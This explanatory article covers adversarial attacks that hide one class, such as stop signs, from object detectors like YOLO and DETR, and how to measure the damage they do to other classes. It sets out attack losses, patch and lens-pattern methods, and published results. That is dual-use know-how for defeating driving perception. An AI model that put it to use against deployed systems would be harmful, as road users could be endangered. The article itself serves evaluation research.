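# How attacks that hide one class from an object detector affect its detection of other classes

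## How a detector handles many classes and how an attack hides one

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a class label, a confidence score and a rectangular box. Given a photograph of a street with a stop sign, a car and a pedestrian, a working detector returns three boxes with three different labels. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image, or to the scene in front of the camera, that makes the detector err. Some attacks aim to make it miss a single class, such as stop signs. This is the target class, and all others the detector can report are non-target classes. Any loss of detection performance on the non-target classes, such as missing the car as well, is the attack's collateral damage. Some loss is plausible because one neural network computes the boxes and labels for all classes from the same pixels.

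### From pixels to detections

Many attack studies use detectors of the YOLO family, which *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced. The original detector resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels, passes it once through a convolutional network (a stack of learned filters) and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting that object. Each cell predicts two candidate boxes, so the network produces 98 candidates per image, regardless of how many objects the image contains.

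Each candidate box consists of five numbers. Four give its position and size. The fifth is a confidence, which training pushes towards zero where a cell holds no object, and otherwise towards the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Later work separates out objectness, the part of this number that scores whether a location holds an object of any class. The cell also outputs a probability for each class, conditional on containing an object. The detector multiplies objectness by each class probability to score the box for that class. If the box around the stop sign has an objectness of 0.9, and the cell gives probabilities of 0.8 for a stop sign and 0.05 for a pedestrian, the box scores 0.72 as a stop sign and 0.045 as a pedestrian.

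The detector then discards every candidate whose score falls below a threshold. Several of the remaining candidates often cover the same object, so the detector removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression. This procedure keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the best remaining box. Implementations usually apply it to each class separately, so that a stop-sign box does not delete the box of a car parked behind it.

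An attacker can therefore hide the sign by lowering its stop-sign probability, the objectness at its location, or both. The choice matters for the other two objects because objectness is not specific to any class. A change to the image that lowered objectness everywhere would remove the car and the pedestrian from the list along with the sign.

A later version, *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), kept this scheme but gave every candidate box its own class scores and made predictions on three grids of different resolutions. For COCO, a standard set of photographs labelled with 80 classes, each box has four coordinates, one objectness score and 80 class scores. The class scores come from independent classifiers and need not sum to one, so lowering the stop-sign score does not in itself raise another class's score.

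Current YOLO models have no objectness output. YOLOv8, from 2023, dropped the separate objectness branch, according to *Student Classroom Behavior Recognition Based on Improved YOLOv8s* (2026). *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version, which has two output heads. One gives four box numbers and one score per class at each of 8,400 locations. The other, used by default, returns at most 300 detections and needs no non-maximum suppression. An attack that works by lowering objectness in YOLOv3 or YOLOv5 has no corresponding number to lower in these models, but it may still disturb the features they use to compute class scores.

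### Two-stage and transformer detectors

YOLO is a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes and classes together. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector with two stages. The first module slides over the network's feature map and, at each position, scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes as "object" or "not object", regardless of class. The best of these proposals, 300 per image in the main experiments, go to a second module that assigns a class and refines the box. Both modules use the same convolutional features. If an attack prevents the first module from proposing a region around a stop sign, a car or a pedestrian, the second module cannot classify that object.

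Transformer detectors don't use the grid. In DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), a convolutional network extracts features and a transformer processes them using attention, which lets every position draw on every other. The model has a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, and each one predicts either a class and a box or the label "no object". Training matches each real object to exactly one query, so the model learns not to produce duplicates and needs no suppression step. DETR has no separate objectness score either. The "no object" label competes directly with the real classes, since each query's probabilities must sum to one. Each prediction can also use the whole image as context, so an attack in one place could affect predictions elsewhere.

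The families have become less distinct. The overview *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, revised September 2026) describes a YOLO27 generation in which the two smaller models are convolutional and the two larger ones use object queries.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. They measure agreement with intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a stop sign measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67, which counts as a correct detection under the common threshold of 0.5. If the detector's box were 50 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would be 0.33, and the result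 would count as both a false detection and a missed sign.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes for a class that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects of that class that it finds. Both depend on how low a score one is prepared to accept, so the usual practice is to rank all boxes for a class by score and go down the list. Take a test set with four stop signs in which the detector reports five:

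| Rank | Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which benchmarks approximate by averaging precision at evenly spaced recall levels. The first two signs each cover a quarter of the recall range at full precision, the third covers a quarter at 0.75, and the sign that the detector never found adds nothing, so the AP is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.69. If an attack removes the correct boxes at ranks 2 and 4, the detector finds only one sign and the AP falls to 0.25.

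Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over a stated set of classes. Suppose that before an attack, a detector's AP is 0.80 for cars, 0.71 for pedestrians and 0.68 for the class the attack aims to hide, which gives an mAP of 0.73. If the attack lowers the target class to 0.26 and leaves the other two unchanged, mAP drops to 0.59. An attack that lowered all three classes to 0.59 would produce the same mAP.

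AP depends only on the order of the scores within a class, a property Redmon and Farhadi criticized in 2018. An attack that halved the score of every car box would leave the AP for cars unchanged, as long as the boxes stayed above the cut-off used in the evaluation. That cut-off can be very low, such as the 0.005 used in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019). A vehicle that discarded every box scoring under 0.5 could therefore miss many cars under such an attack, even though the AP for cars stayed the same.

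### How an attack finds its perturbation

During training, a program shows the network an image, computes a loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) and adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The gradient gives that direction. An attacker can run the same calculation with the roles exchanged, as Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, do: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The attacker chooses a desired wrong output, defines a loss L that is small when the detector produces it, and repeatedly updates the image x:

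x ← clip( x − α · sign(∂L/∂x) )

The gradient ∂L/∂x shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss. The update moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that helps the attack, and "clip" keeps the total change within a set limit. The change looks like noise or is invisible, but unlike random noise of the same strength, it moves every pixel in a direction that the network is sensitive to.

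Chow and colleagues tested an attack designed to make a detector return an empty list, changing each pixel by no more than about 3% of the brightness range. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 classes, the attack reduced a YOLOv3 detector's mAP from 83.43% to 0.31%. To hide only stop signs, an attacker would write a loss that refers only to stop signs. That loss would include no term for keeping or removing detections of cars or pedestrians unless the attacker added one.

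### Where the perturbation lies

Most physical attacks put a printed patch on the object itself. A patch covers a limited area but can change the pixels there as much as the attacker likes. In an experiment in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), the patch sits on the side of a vehicle, fills a quarter of its bounding box and lowers the objectness score. The detector recognises only vehicles, so the experiment cannot show how the patch affects non-target classes. The attacker also needs access to each object to be hidden and must put a separate patch on it.

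A patch can also lie away from the object it is meant to hide. Saha and colleagues pasted one into the top left corner of the image, where it covered less than 6% of the area and touched no object of the class they wanted to hide. This can work because the receptive field of an output, the region of the image that can influence it, often extends far beyond the object.

An attacker can also place the perturbation on the camera lens, as Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) did against stop signs in *The Translucent Patch*. Anything stuck to the lens appears in every frame, wherever the signs are. Lastly, the perturbation can cover the whole image, changing every pixel slightly, as in the attacks of Chow and colleagues. This normally requires access to the digital image, and it alters the pixels of the car and the pedestrian as directly as those of the sign.

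### What the attacker knows and prepares in advance

For a per-image perturbation, the attacker computes a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single change, optimised beforehand on a training set, that the attacker applies to every image. Universal perturbations are usually weaker. The per-image attack cut YOLOv3's mAP to 0.31%, while the universal attack of Chow and colleagues cut it to 14.16%. On SSD512, the figures were 9.90% and 46.17%. Universal perturbations are more practical because they are faster to apply. For a smaller YOLOv3 model, optimising one took eight hours, but applying it took about a thousandth of a second, compared with 0.37 seconds to compute a new per-image perturbation.

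Calculating gradients requires the network's weights, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can either optimise against a similar detector and hope that the perturbation transfers, or query the detector many times and observe how its scores change. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists a query-based attack with a budget of 110,000 queries. The labels are not always used strictly. Chow and colleagues call their universal attack black-box because it needs no computation on the detector when it is used, but they optimised the perturbation on the same detector they attacked.

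### Three meanings of "targeted"

Researchers use "targeted" for at least three different aims. Zolfi and colleagues use it for hiding every object of one class, stop signs, and call the remaining classes "untargeted". Saha and colleagues call that a "blindness" attack and reserve "targeted" for relabelling, which makes the detector report whatever it sees as a class the attacker chose. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the "targeted objects" are the individual objects that an attack hides from the detector. Chow and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any attack with a specified outcome, including one that makes every object vanish.

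These aims have different effects. A patch on one stop sign may hide that sign while the detector still finds the next one down the road, so the AP of the class hardly changes. Relabelling lowers the AP of the original class and also produces false detections of another. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) includes two images in which the detector labels stop signs as umbrellas but still finds a person in one and a car in the other. These chosen examples establish that an attack can alter one class without erasing nearby objects of other classes, but they don't show how often this happens.

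An attacker who wants to hide one class may have a practical reason to leave the others alone, because a detector that fails everywhere is noticed. If a driving system reports no cars, pedestrians or signs on a busy road, an operator or a simple software check can recognise the fault. If it still detects the cars and pedestrians and misses only the stop sign, the output looks normal until the vehicle reaches the junction. This motive is weaker for someone who carries a printed patch past a surveillance camera and does not mind if the camera misses a bicycle too. Zolfi and colleagues explicitly optimised their lens pattern to spare the other classes and to be as unnoticeable as possible.

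## How damage to the other classes is measured

To measure damage to the other classes, an evaluator runs the detector on the same test images with and without the attack and scores each class separately. The drop in a class's score is its score without the attack, called the clean baseline, minus its score with the attack. The evaluator reports the target class's drop and the mean drop across the non-target classes separately.

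Let AP_c be the average precision of class c, t the target class and K the number of classes in the test. Then:

target drop: D_t = AP_t(clean) − AP_t(attacked)

non-target drop: D_n = mean of [ AP_c(clean) − AP_c(attacked) ] over all classes c other than t

drop gap: G = D_t − D_n

The drop gap comes from work on image classifiers, which give a whole image one label. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) built universal perturbations that make a classifier fail on chosen classes while it keeps working on the rest. They computed the fall in accuracy for each group and called the difference the absolute accuracy drop gap. For a detector, AP replaces accuracy. Unlike a classifier's test image, a detector's often contains both target and non-target classes, so a patch beside a stop sign may also be beside a car.

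A large gap between the drops in accuracy on target and non-target classes means that the attack is selective, but readers also need both drops to see how much it harms the other classes. In one set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues attacked different groups of classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Two of these groups had similar gaps, at 63.9 and 66.1 points, but accuracy on the non-target classes fell by 14.7 points in the first case and only 3.1 in the second. The gaps were similar because the first attack also reduced accuracy on its target classes more.

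The clean baselines matter too, because a class that starts at an AP of 20 cannot lose more than 20 points. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the loss in mAP by the clean mAP to compare detectors that start from different levels. The same calculation works for single classes. A class that falls from 20 to 10 loses half of its AP, while one that falls from 80 to 70 loses an eighth, although both lose 10 points.

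### How overall mAP dilutes a single class

Many studies report only the mAP over all classes. Its fall is a weighted average of the two drops, in which the target class has a weight of one in K:

fall in mAP = [ D_t + (K − 1) · D_n ] / K

Suppose that, on the 80 classes of COCO, one attack takes the target class from an AP of 60 to 0 and leaves the other 79 classes untouched, while another leaves the target untouched and costs each of the other classes 5 points:

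| Attack | Target drop | Mean non-target drop | Drop gap | Fall in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the target, spares the rest | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Spares the target, harms the rest | 0 | 5 | −5 | 4.94 |

Measured by mAP, the attack that failed completely appears more than six times as strong as the one that succeeded completely. A perfectly selective attack would lower mAP only slightly, but so would an attack that does almost nothing.

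If a study gives the fall in mAP and the target drop for the same images and classes, a reader can calculate the average drop for the other classes: D_n = (K × fall in mAP − D_t) / (K − 1), where K is the number of classes and D_t is the target drop. With 80 classes, a fall in mAP of 4 points and a target drop of 60 points, the other classes lost an average of 3.3 points each. The reader also needs to check how each study uses the term "mAP". Nguyen and colleagues use "AP" for the average over all classes at one IoU threshold and "mAP" for the average over several thresholds, so their AP is what most attack papers call mAP.

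### Miss rates in physical tests

AP requires a ranking of all boxes over a fully labelled test set. A physical test often consists of video of a few objects, and researchers then tend to count misses:

miss rate of class c = objects of class c that the detector fails to report / all objects of class c in the images

Nguyen and colleagues call this quantity the false negative rate in their survey, and Zolfi and colleagues call it the "fooling rate" in their lens-pattern study. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) adds a "disappearance rate" of the same form, on the grounds that mAP and mean recall alone are not enough to describe the patches' effects.

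Detectors also miss objects when nobody attacks them, so measuring an attack's effect requires subtracting the clean miss rate from the miss rate under attack. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, call this difference the attack gain. They use it for hiding attacks because a detector may miss an object seen from far away or at a steep angle even without a patch. Their method rebuilds a real scene in 3D from photographs and renders every view with and without the patch, so both rates come from the same camera positions. In an ordinary road test, the evaluator has to drive the route again without the attack, and the light and traffic may differ.

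An experiment by Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, illustrates how large the error can be. They placed a green vase behind a transparent sheet, stuck patches designed to hide vases on the sheet, and ran the detector YOLOv2 on 500 video frames for each of 20 combinations of distance, lighting and patch position. With the vase an inch behind the sheet under an LED lamp and no patch, the detector missed it in all 500 frames. With one of the optimised patches slightly to the right of centre, it missed the vase in 498. Subtracting the 100% miss rate without a patch from the 99.6% with one gives an effect of −0.4 percentage points, whereas the 99.6% alone would suggest a nearly perfect attack.

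Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero therefore score a patch by its average effect over all conditions:

score = average over conditions of (detections without the patch − detections with the patch) / number of frames

A score of 1 means the detector always found the vase without the patch and never found it with the patch. A negative score means the patch helped the detector, which happened in some individual conditions. In the LED condition just described, for example, a blank square of white paper raised the number of detections from 0 to 500.

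This correction may matter even more for non-target classes. Researchers who study attacks on stop signs normally choose scenes in which the detector reliably finds the sign. The same scenes may contain distant cars or half-hidden cyclists that the detector often misses even without an attack, and all of these misses would count as collateral damage if they were not subtracted.

Evaluators can also leave such misses out of the test. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, discard all images in which the detector finds no person before the attack, so some of the detector's earlier failures don't count as successes for the attack. But if an evaluator applies this rule object by object, even a harmless change to the image will seem to do some damage. Any small change can make the detector lose an object it only just found,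 and a newly detected object that it only just missed before can't offset that loss because the evaluator has already removed it.

Miss rates also depend on the confidence threshold. Zolfi and colleagues counted an object as missed if its score was below 0.4, while Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, set the limit at 0.5. If an attack lowers a car's score from 0.70 to 0.45, the car counts as detected under the first threshold and as missed under the second. In the vase experiment, at 15 inches under the LED lamp, YOLOv2 found the vase in all 500 frames both without a patch and with the weakest of the three optimised patches in the centre. However, the average confidence was 0.872 without the patch and 0.763 with it. At a threshold of 0.8, many of the frames with the patch would have counted as misses.

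An evaluator should fix the confidence threshold before the test, ideally at the deployed system's value, and use it for both target and non-target classes. Reporting miss rates at two or three thresholds shows whether the conclusion depends on the threshold. It also reveals drops in confidence that may not change AP.

### Control patches

A patch can reduce detection simply by covering part of the scene. To separate this from the effect of optimisation, the evaluator repeats the test with a control patch of the same size and position but with plain or random content. The drop in detection from the clean baseline to the control comes from the presence of such a patch, and any further drop with the adversarial patch comes from its optimised pattern.

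Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, provide a clear example. They trained three sizes of YOLOv5 to find ships in images taken from above and compared their adversarial patches with patches of random noise. The last two columns follow from their AP values at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | Clean AP | AP with random patch | AP with adversarial patch | Loss with random patch | Further loss from optimisation |
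|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-M | 99.0 | 92.7 | 38.5 | 6.3 | 54.2 |
| YOLOv5-S | 99.0 | 88.3 | 38.5 | 10.7 | 49.8 |
| YOLOv5-N | 99.0 | 88.8 | 30.9 | 10.2 | 57.9 |

The adversarial patch lowered the YOLOv5-S score by 60.5 points, of which random noise would have accounted for 10.7. The clean value of 99.0 is somewhat higher than the 96.6 that Liu and colleagues give for the same detector elsewhere in their paper. The remaining 49.8 points, attributed to optimisation, do not depend on the clean value, which is another advantage of using random noise as a control.

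This study includes only ships, so it does not measure damage to other classes, but the same three conditions would work for every class of a multi-class detector. Suppose the AP for cars is 70 on clean images, 66 with a control patch and 65 with a patch optimised against stop signs. The full 5-point loss matters to someone who relies on the detector, but only 1 point is due to the optimisation against stop signs. Without the control, a researcher would attribute the whole loss to that optimisation and might wrongly conclude that hiding one class inevitably harms another.

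The control can have a large effect of its own. In the vase experiment, the square of white paper scored 0.241, more than one of the patches that Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero had optimised to hide the vase (0.135) and almost half as much as the best patch (0.536). Much of the paper's effect was probably due to obstruction. When the vase stood 20 inches behind the sheet and the paper was in the centre, the detector never found the vase, and Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suspect that the paper hid most of it from the camera.

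A control patch that does not cover the objects may barely lower AP. Saha and colleagues placed their patch in a corner of the image and measured a mean AP of 76.33 with a white patch, 76.20 with random noise and 55.42 with the adversarial patch. The white and random controls gave nearly the same result, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues found no significant difference when they replaced their white control with other colours.

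A perturbation that covers the whole image needs a different control, such as random noise of the same strength. As the control for their lens pattern, Zolfi and colleagues used the same number of translucent shapes with random positions and colours.

### Objects under the patch and boxes on top of it

A patch that is pasted at a fixed place in many images will sometimes land on a non-target object. If it covers a pedestrian completely, no detector could find that pedestrian, and the miss reveals nothing about how the network handles the other classes. Pavlitskaya and colleagues deal with this by building the control into the success rate. For each image they compute

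success = max( 0, 1 − objects detected with the adversarial patch / objects detected with the white patch )

and then average over all images. Suppose a clean image has six detected objects, a white patch covers one of them, and the detector finds two with the adversarial patch. Compared with the white patch, the attack has removed three of five objects, a success of 0.60. Compared with the clean image it would have removed four of six, or 0.67. Their attack aims to suppress every object, so they did not split the result by class, but the formula would work for each class separately. A stricter alternative is to leave out all objects that the patch covers by more than a stated share.

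The formula counts boxes without checking that they belong to real objects. If the detector stops detecting a car and reports an umbrella that isn't there, the count stays the same. In the vase experiment, one patch led the detector to report the vase twice in nearly every frame, which gave 955 detections in 500 frames. Matching each box to one labelled object avoids counting non-existent objects and duplicates.

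The detector can also mistake the patch itself for an object. YOLOv2 labelled some of the vase patches as a mobile phone or a remote control. Such boxes count as false detections in an AP score, so they can sharply lower the AP for a class even if the detector still finds all its real members. For example, a detector that finds all ten phones in a test set, with no false detections, has an AP of 1.0 for phones. If a patch is added to 100 images, and the detector still finds all ten phones but also labels every patch as a phone with a higher score than any real one, the AP falls below 0.1.

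Whether false detections on the patch count as collateral damage depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A false pedestrian detection can make a car brake, so these errors should be reported, but separately from misses. If only AP is given, a reader who sees a large fall will assume that the detector has stopped detecting the class. An evaluator can score the images with and without the boxes that lie on the patch, or report recall alongside AP.

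Cao and colleagues describe a related problem with boxes around real objects. An attack may split the box around a pedestrian into several small ones, or shrink it until its IoU with the true box falls below 0.5. Under the usual rules, either result counts as a missed person and one or more false detections. A vehicle would probably still brake, since the detector reports a person in roughly the right place. Cao and colleagues propose counting an attack on an image as successful only if at least one person in it overlaps no predicted box.

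That rule suits their concern with collisions, but it would be too lenient for measuring damage to other classes in dense traffic. If the detector misses one car and the box for the next car touches it, the missed car counts as found. The rule also applies to whole images, so an image with many objects has more chances to count as a success than an image with one. For non-target classes, it is more informative to keep counting individual objects and report the miss rate at both the usual IoU threshold and a looser one. If a class's miss rate rises at 0.5 but not at 0.1, the attack has displaced its boxes without hiding its objects.

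### Who supplied the labels

Test sets made for one class often have labels for that class only. Researchers then sometimes label the other classes by running the detector on the clean images and treating its output as ground truth. Zolfi and colleagues did this for their non-target classes, so the clean AP for those classes is 100% by construction. Cao and colleagues also use the clean predictions as the reference, and they cite earlier patch studies that do the same.

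Scoring a detector against its own clean-image predictions measures how much its output changes, not how much worse it becomes. If the detector mistakes a letterbox for a person on the clean image and stops doing so under attack, the score goes down although the output has improved. If it misses a cyclist on the clean image and finds the cyclist under attack, that counts as a false detection. Since the clean score is perfect by construction, any change can only lower it, so the non-target drop tends to look larger than it is. There is also an error in the opposite direction, because the labels omit objects the detector missed on the clean image, which may include the small and distant ones it would be most likely to lose under attack.

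If people labelled the target class and the detector labelled the other classes, the comparison between them is uneven. The best remedy is to have people label every class. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can at least use the detector's own labels for the target class too, and measure how far an unoptimised control patch lowers the score from 100.

### Small samples and misleading averages

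Images chosen for their stop signs may contain many cars but hardly any bicycles or fire hydrants. If a class has only four objects in the test set, one miss lowers its recall by 25 percentage points. For a miss rate of 20%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 17 points with 20 objects and 3.5 points with 500.

These margins assume independent observations, but video frames are not independent. In the vase experiment, each frame was almost a copy of the one before it, so most conditions gave either 0 or 500 detections out of 500. The 10,000 frames recorded for each patch therefore contain little more information than the 20 set-ups they came from. Similarly, video of a drive past three parked cars is a sample of three cars, however many frames it contains.

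The attack's effect also varies between runs. Pavlitskaya and colleagues optimised a patch ten times with identical settings and different random starting values, and the success rates differed by up to 3.75%. If a study optimises one patch and finds that the other classes lost 2 points, another patch made the same way might cause a loss of 0 or 4. Only repeated runs can show how much the loss varies, and they take a lot of computing time. Training one patch at random positions took 36 hours in the same study.

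Even with a large and well-labelled test set, an average can hide large differences between classes. An average loss of 1 point across 79 non-target classes could mean that each lost about 1 point, or that 78 lost nothing and one lost 79. For a driving system, the second case could be disastrous if that one class is pedestrians. In Saha and colleagues' results for 20 classes, the adversarial patch caused an average loss of 20.9 points compared with the white patch, but the losses ranged from 5.7 points for one class to 36.9 for another. These losses were intended, since the attack aims to blind the detector to a class, but nothing suggests that unintended losses would be more even.

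The result also depends on how the evaluator averages the miss rate. A mean over classes weights each class equally, while a pooled miss rate weights each object equally and so mostly reflects the common classes. If an attack hides every bicycle and no car in a test set of 950 cars and 50 bicycles, the pooled miss rate rises by 5 percentage points and the mean over classes by 50. A table with one row per class removes the ambiguity. If there is no room for one, the evaluator should at least name the worst-hit class.

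### The lack of a standard

Few studies follow all of these steps, and no common standard requires them to. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues found it difficult to compare attacks fairly from published papers alone, because the studies used different detectors, datasets and metrics. Some also attacked all classes, while others attacked only the person class.

In February 2026, comparing attacks across papers was still almost impossible, according to Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. They note that each paper defines success in its own way. One study of relabelling counts the attack as successful if the box with the new label has an IoU above 0.3. A study of a vanishing attack instead defines when the detector succeeds, counting a prediction as correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence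 exceeds a detector-specific threshold. Winter, Martini and colleagues consider mAP a good measure of a detector's overall performance but a poor measure of whether an attack achieved its specific aim.

Software details can affect the results more than the attack does. Winter and colleagues tested the vanishing attack of Chow and colleagues on two implementations of YOLOv3 with similar clean scores. mAP fell from 78.72% to 17.22% on the implementation from the original work, but only from 75.84% to 66.87% on the other. Another attack reduced the mAP of DETR to 13.23%, but it recovered to 66.56% when they scaled the attacked images back to their original size. An attack that has stopped working doesn't damage the other classes either, so a low non-target drop is evidence of selectivity only if the target drop, measured in the same run, is high.

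Winter and colleagues propose a common benchmark with two additional metrics. The first is an AP computed after merging all classes into one, which shows whether the detector still locates objects even if it mislabels them. The second is the share of all real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. Together they distinguish hiding from relabelling. For example, one relabelling attack on YOLOv3 lowered the second metric by 51.0% but the first by only 19.5%. Neither metric separates the target class from the others. If stop signs make up 2% of the objects in a test set and an attack hides all of them, the second metric falls by at most 2 points. The benchmark also excludes patches, and it contains no hiding attack because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with public code.

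*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* provides a benchmark specific to patch research and criticises earlier studies for inconsistent parameters, attacks and patch placement. It standardises all three for pedestrian detection and, for hiding attacks, reports AP only for persons. Some of its images come from COCO, so those images could also be used to score the other 79 classes.

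Cao and colleagues also focus on people. They list nine earlier patch attacks, eight of them evaluated with mAP, and argue that this metric exaggerates the danger. Their own metric corrects the exaggeration for pedestrians but was not designed to measure effects on anything else in the image. A study could adopt any of these three proposals in full without reporting how the attack affected detection of the non-target classes.

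A sound report on collateral damage would contain:

- the clean, control and attacked score of the target class and of every non-target class, with the number of objects in each
- the target drop, the mean non-target drop, the drop gap and the worst-hit class
- for physical tests, miss rates with and without the attack in matched scenes
- the confidence and IoU thresholds, fixed before the test
- the origin of the labels for each class
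- the treatment of objects under the patch and of boxes on it
- the variation between repeated optimisations and between scenes

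## The case that one class can be hidden and the rest spared

Because a detector scores each class separately, an attacker can write a loss with two terms. The first falls as fewer objects of the target class are detected, and the second, the preservation term, rises when the scores of the other classes change. Minimising their sum should produce a perturbation that, for example, hides stop signs but leaves cars and pedestrians detected, provided that such a perturbation exists.

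A simplified example suggests why an attack should often be able to lower one class's score without lowering another's. Suppose an attacker can darken two pixels by one step each. Darkening pixel A lowers the stop-sign score by 0.3 and does not affect the car score. Darkening pixel B lowers both scores by 0.4. An attacker who considers only the sign will darken both pixels, which lowers the sign score by 0.7 and the car score by 0.4. If the attacker's objective also includes a strong enough penalty for lowering the car score, the best choice is to darken only A, which lowers the sign score by 0.3 and leaves the car score unchanged.

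A real image gives the attacker far more choice. At 640 by 640 pixels with three colour channels, it has about 1.2 million adjustable values, while a street scene may contain twenty objects whose scores the attacker needs to keep steady. The attacker can combine many small changes so that their effects on the other objects cancel out while their effects on the sign add up. The perturbation can cover the other objects too, since changing a car's pixels need not lower the car's score.

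However, sparing the car weakens the attack on the sign, by more than half in the example. The more the two classes depend on the same features, the weaker the attack becomes, and if every pixel behaved like B, no selective attack would be possible. A universal perturbation is even harder to make selective, because one fixed change has to spare the other classes in images the attacker has never seen. Only experiments can establish how much selectivity remains under these conditions. Two studies included a preservation term and measured the non-target classes separately. Both come from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and share two authors, so they are not fully independent.

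### A pattern on the camera lens

The lens pattern of Zolfi and colleagues is a difficult test of the idea that one class can be hidden and the rest spared, because the pattern can lie over any object in view and the attacker has little control over its details. It consists of blurred, translucent, coloured ovals, and the optimiser adjusts only the position, size, slant and colour of each. That makes eight numbers per oval, or 64 for the eight ovals of the main experiment, instead of 1.2 million.

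The loss has four parts. The most heavily weighted is the detector's confidence in the stop sign, which is objectness multiplied by class probability. In preliminary experiments, only this product gave adequate results, and lowering either factor alone did not. Another part is the IoU between the predicted and the true box of the sign, which pushes the predicted box off the object. A small part penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The remaining part is the preservation term:

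P = (1/M) · Σ | conf_c(clean) − conf_c(patch) |, summed over all classes c in the image other than the target

Here conf_c is the detector's confidence for class c, and M is the number of classes in the image. The term penalises any change in confidence, including an improvement. If the confidence for a car falls from 0.9 to 0.7, that adds 0.2 to the sum, and so does a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 for a pedestrian.

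Zolfi and colleagues searched for the best weights and settled on 0.74 for the confidence in the sign, 0.15 for the IoU, 0.10 for the preservation term and 0.01 for the colours. With these weights, the preservation term restrains the attack only lightly. Lowering the sign's confidence by 0.10 reduces the loss by 0.074, enough to offset an average change of 0.74 in the confidences of the other classes. The search could set the confidence and IoU weights to zero, to test whether the attack needed both parts. Zolfi and colleagues report no such test for the preservation term, so their results show how selective the finished pattern is but not how much that term contributes to its selectivity.

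The pattern was optimised against YOLOv5 on street images from two datasets and tested on about 500 images from a third. Eight of COCO's 80 classes were kept because they matter for driving: person, bicycle, car, bus, truck, traffic light, fire hydrant and stop sign. The AP for stop signs fell by 42.5 points, from 95.17 to 52.70, while the AP for the other classes fell by 17.3 points, from 100 to 82.69. The difference between the two drops, called the drop gap, is 25.2 points.

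With a control pattern of random ovals, the other classes scored about 92.8, so about 7 of the 17 points lost come from having any ovals on the lens, and about 10 from optimising the pattern against stop signs. The true loss may be smaller than either figure, because the labels for the other classes came from YOLOv5 itself, which fixes its clean score at 100. Zolfi and colleagues also give only a single figure for all seven non-target classes, so a large loss in one of them could go unnoticed.

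Later surveys overstate the result. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) says the pattern leaves the rest of the objects "untouched", and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes their detection as "intact". Neither mentions that the other classes lost 17 points.

### Stronger patterns do more damage to both groups

Zolfi and colleagues also varied the number of ovals while keeping their maximum opacity at 0.4. The table adds the eight-oval pattern from the main experiment, and the drops follow from the clean scores of 95.17 and 100:

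| Ovals | Stop-sign AP | AP of other classes | Stop-sign drop | Drop of other classes | Drop gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.15 | 95.44 | 4.0 | 4.6 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 77.45 | 91.72 | 17.7 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| 7 | 65.01 | 83.23 | 30.2 | 16.8 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 52.70 | 82.69 | 42.5 | 17.3 | 25.2 |
| 10 | 53.11 | 77.65 | 42.1 | 22.4 | 19.7 |
| 15 | 47.90 | 72.49 | 47.3 | 27.5 | 19.8 |

In another series they kept eight ovals and varied the maximum opacity:

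| Maximum opacity | Stop-sign AP | AP of other classes | Stop-sign drop | Drop of other classes | Drop gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.85 | 98.26 | 1.3 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 | 70.13 | 88.25 | 25.0 | 11.8 | 13.3 |
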